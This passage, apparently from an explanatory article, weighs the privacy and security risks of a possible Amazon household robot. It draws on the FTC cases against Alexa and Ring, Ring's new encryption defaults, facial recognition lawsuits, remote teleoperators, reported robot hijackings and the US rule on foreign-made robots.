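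In the Alexa case, the FTC said that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them, and even then failed to remove the transcripts from all its databases. The FTC also said that Amazon improved Alexa using recordings it should have deleted. More than 800,000 children had Alexa profiles, according to EPIC, a privacy organization.

Amazon paid a $25 million penalty. The court's order also required it to delete child profiles unused for 18 months unless a parent wanted to keep them, according to the Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. Amazon may not create or improve a data product using recordings that a customer has asked it to delete.

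This case is more directly relevant to a new robot because Amazon had assured parents that they could delete the recordings. Rausch offers Alexa customers similar controls today. The settlement gives Amazon a legal reason to honor them, but families still cannot check whether Amazon has deleted everything.

### Changes to Echo and Ring since then

On March 28, 2025, Amazon withdrew a setting that let some Echo owners keep their voice recordings from going to the cloud. It said its new generative AI features rely on the cloud's processing power (BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*). The Washington Times (2025) reported that only three models had offered the setting. One was the Echo Show 10, which the Astro team had worked on.

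Affected customers can still have Amazon delete each recording after processing it, but they lose Alexa's personalized features if they do, according to The Conversation (2025). The change affected few devices, but it shows that Amazon is willing to remove local processing from a product people already own, so customers who buy a robot because it keeps images on the device have no guarantee that it will continue to do so.

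Ring's change went the other way. Its old default was to encrypt videos but keep the keys, so its cloud services could open them at any time. In August 2026 it announced a new default, which it began introducing in September. Ring's *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The system encrypts each camera's video with keys that change every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Someone who stole one key could open only five minutes of video from one camera.
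2. Ring receives a copy of the keys but can unlock them only inside a secure enclave, an isolated part of its cloud, to run features the customer has turned on.
3. Ring deletes its copy after 24 hours. The customer's phone, tablet or browser keeps its own.
4. If the customer later uses a feature that needs an older video, the app lends Ring the key temporarily.

Customers can also choose end-to-end encryption, where Ring never gets a key, but they lose features such as searching their videos. TechSpot's *Ring rolls out new privacy-focused encryption* (2026) says that with older cameras, the new encryption starts only when the video reaches the cloud. Even Fight for the Future's *Ring = ICE*, a campaign page that urged people to turn off their Ring cameras at Halloween, calls the new default a big improvement that will limit access by employees and the police.

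Ring is applying the new default to the Drone Cam, and Amazon could do the same for a household robot. But if the robot's AI model runs in a data center, Amazon's computers need unencrypted images to steer the robot, so those images can't be end-to-end encrypted. Deleting the keys within a day would still prevent Amazon from building a permanent archive that it could open at any time.

### New uses for cameras people already own

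Software can change what a camera does after someone has bought it. Ring's Search Party feature uses AI to look for lost dogs in video from a neighborhood's outdoor cameras, and AppleInsider reported that owners take part unless they opt out. Ring advertised the feature during the Super Bowl in February 2026. According to DW, viewers and privacy experts pointed out that the same technology could track people. Ring then dropped a planned partnership with Flock Safety, which supplies surveillance technology to the police.

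Another Ring feature, Familiar Faces, learns to recognize people who come to the door. In June, *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent* (Hale, 2026) reported a proposed class action by people who say they never agreed to this. *Your Face on File* (SmarterArticles, 2026) listed one such suit against Amazon and two against Google, over its similar cameras, by October. Both companies have turned the features off in Illinois, which has the strictest consent law. Amazon might have to sell a robot there without facial recognition, which would leave it unable to tell a resident from a burglar. The dispute would also be sharper indoors, because a nanny or a cleaner may spend hours with the robot, far longer than the few seconds a courier spends at the door.

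Mozilla's *Ring Doorbell Pro Privacy Review* criticizes automatic updates for leaving Ring in control of how the doorbell behaves. Without them, though, many owners would never install security fixes. Amazon could reduce this conflict between control and security by installing fixes automatically but asking owners before it adds a new use for the cameras.

### Remote workers who can see into the home

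Teleoperation lets a stranger see inside a home, and the operator needs a fairly clear picture to do the work. When 1X opened orders for its NEO robot in October 2025, it said that remote operators may connect only with the owner's approval, that owners can put rooms off limits, and that software can blur people in the picture. Blurring people still leaves other private details visible, such as letters on a table or medicine beside a bed.

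Amazon already sells a more limited kind of remote viewing. In 2022 it planned to connect Astro to Virtual Security Guard, a paid Ring service in which an outside company monitors a customer's cameras (*Amazon’s Ring announces plan to use a robot for security patrols*). Ring still offers the service, and eWeek's *Ring Rolls Out AI-Powered Security Tools and Hub-Free Sensors* describes a live agent reviewing footage while the camera warns an intruder off. A remote worker folding laundry through a robot may see inside the home for an hour while the family is there, whereas a guard looks when something seems wrong, often while the family is out.

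How much privacy people give up depends mostly on how well the robot works alone. Suppose it does chores for an hour a day. If it needed an operator for 0.2 percent of that time, the share that Sunday reported for its laundry robot, strangers would see inside the home for about 44 minutes a year. If operators did half the work, that would rise to more than 180 hours. Better autonomy therefore also improves privacy, although Amazon may need recordings from many homes to achieve it.

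The Ring case suggests another safeguard, which is to give owners access to a permanent log of every remote session. This would make the kind of snooping the FTC described much easier to discover. Amazon has not said whether its robot will have remote operators.

### Taking control of the robot

Someone who breaks into a robot can choose where to look, rather than seeing only the one room a fixed camera shows. In the Ring case, the FTC alleged that intruders had reached the videos or profiles of about 55,000 American customers, often by trying passwords stolen from other websites. Some used the cameras' speakers to shout racist insults at children, and others threatened a family and demanded a ransom.

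The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in October 2024 that hackers had taken over several Ecovacs robot vacuums in American homes, used them to shout abuse, and chased a dog with one. In September 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw in several Unitree robots, including the G1 humanoid, that let someone nearby take control of them via Bluetooth. A compromised robot could then hack others within range.

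A hacked robot with hands could do more harm than a hacked vacuum, for example by opening a door or turning on a stove. Sprout's separate safety processors would limit some attacks, because an intruder who controlled only the main computer might not be able to make the robot move dangerously. That protection would disappear if the intruder could also rewrite the safety software. Fauna has not published an independent security test.

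The simplest defense is a switch that physically cuts power to the cameras and motors, because no software can override it. Amazon said Astro's off button stopped both, but did not explain in its announcement whether the button physically cut their power. A walking robot would need to sit or kneel before the power is cut, or it might fall on someone.

### Whether it matters where the robot is made

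The July 2026 restrictions resulted from a US determination about the dangers of foreign-made robots. The dangers quoted by the FCC included that hostile actors could use the data "to surveil Americans" or could "remotely commandeer the robots".

Much of this reasoning would also apply to a robot built in the United States. Robots are vulnerable because they have cameras, motors and a network connection. Ring is a Californian company, and the attackers in its case needed only weak account security. Who can see a robot's recordings depends more on who runs the servers, and which government can give that company orders, than on where the robot was assembled. The rule blocks a new robot that an American company builds in Japan, but it does not block one that the company builds in the United States with poor password protection.

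Where a robot is made matters more for tampering that happens before it is sold. Someone in a factory could add a hidden component or alter the software on a chip, and foreign governments can pressure manufacturers in their own countries. Regulators can't take every model apart, so a rule about where robots come from is easier to enforce than a rule about how secure they are. These are fair reasons for caution about some countries and some parts, but much weaker reasons for caution about allies. The agencies also separately aimed to reduce dependence on foreign supply chains.

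The rule therefore gives families little assurance. An American-made Amazon robot could comply with it and still send video to the cloud, let contractors watch that video, or be hacked by someone with a stolen password.

### What people say and what they buy

Little recent polling helps predict how many households would accept such a robot, and no pollster appears to have asked about one from Amazon by name. The answers would depend heavily on the wording, because people asked whether they want a robot that does the laundry are thinking mainly about laundry. A useful question would also mention the price, the maker, the cameras and any remote operators.

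Many people keep smart speakers despite worrying about their privacy. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey of American adults, about a quarter had a smart speaker, and 54 percent of those owners were at least somewhat concerned about how much personal data it collected. The number of Alexa devices has since passed half a billion, though many families own several.

These sales show that a large market can form despite concern about privacy, but not that people would accept any device. Speakers are cheap and stationary, and doorbell cameras mostly point outward. The sales figures also don't include people who refused to buy either. Customers who accept a camera may still object to a new use for it, as the reaction to Search Party shows.

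Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, argues that a moving camera can be less intrusive than fixed ones. He told CNBC that people like indoor cameras but don't necessarily want them all over the house, and one drone can cover several rooms. Ring says the camera is off while the drone is in its dock, and the loud propellers make it hard to miss in flight. Guariglia and Budington (2026) disagree in *Amazon Ring’s New Indoor Surveillance Drone Is Not Compatible with Privacy*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They advise customers to think twice before buying the drone.

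Siminoff's argument works for a drone that flies for eight minutes after an alarm, but not for a robot that tidies quietly for hours, with its cameras on, while people are home. Such a robot would have to offer much more in return for the loss of privacy.

Ring plans to ship the Drone Cam on January 27, 2027, if the FCC authorizes it. It does no chores and costs far less than a robot with arms, so its sales should be a fairly direct measure of how many people will let an Amazon camera move around their homes.
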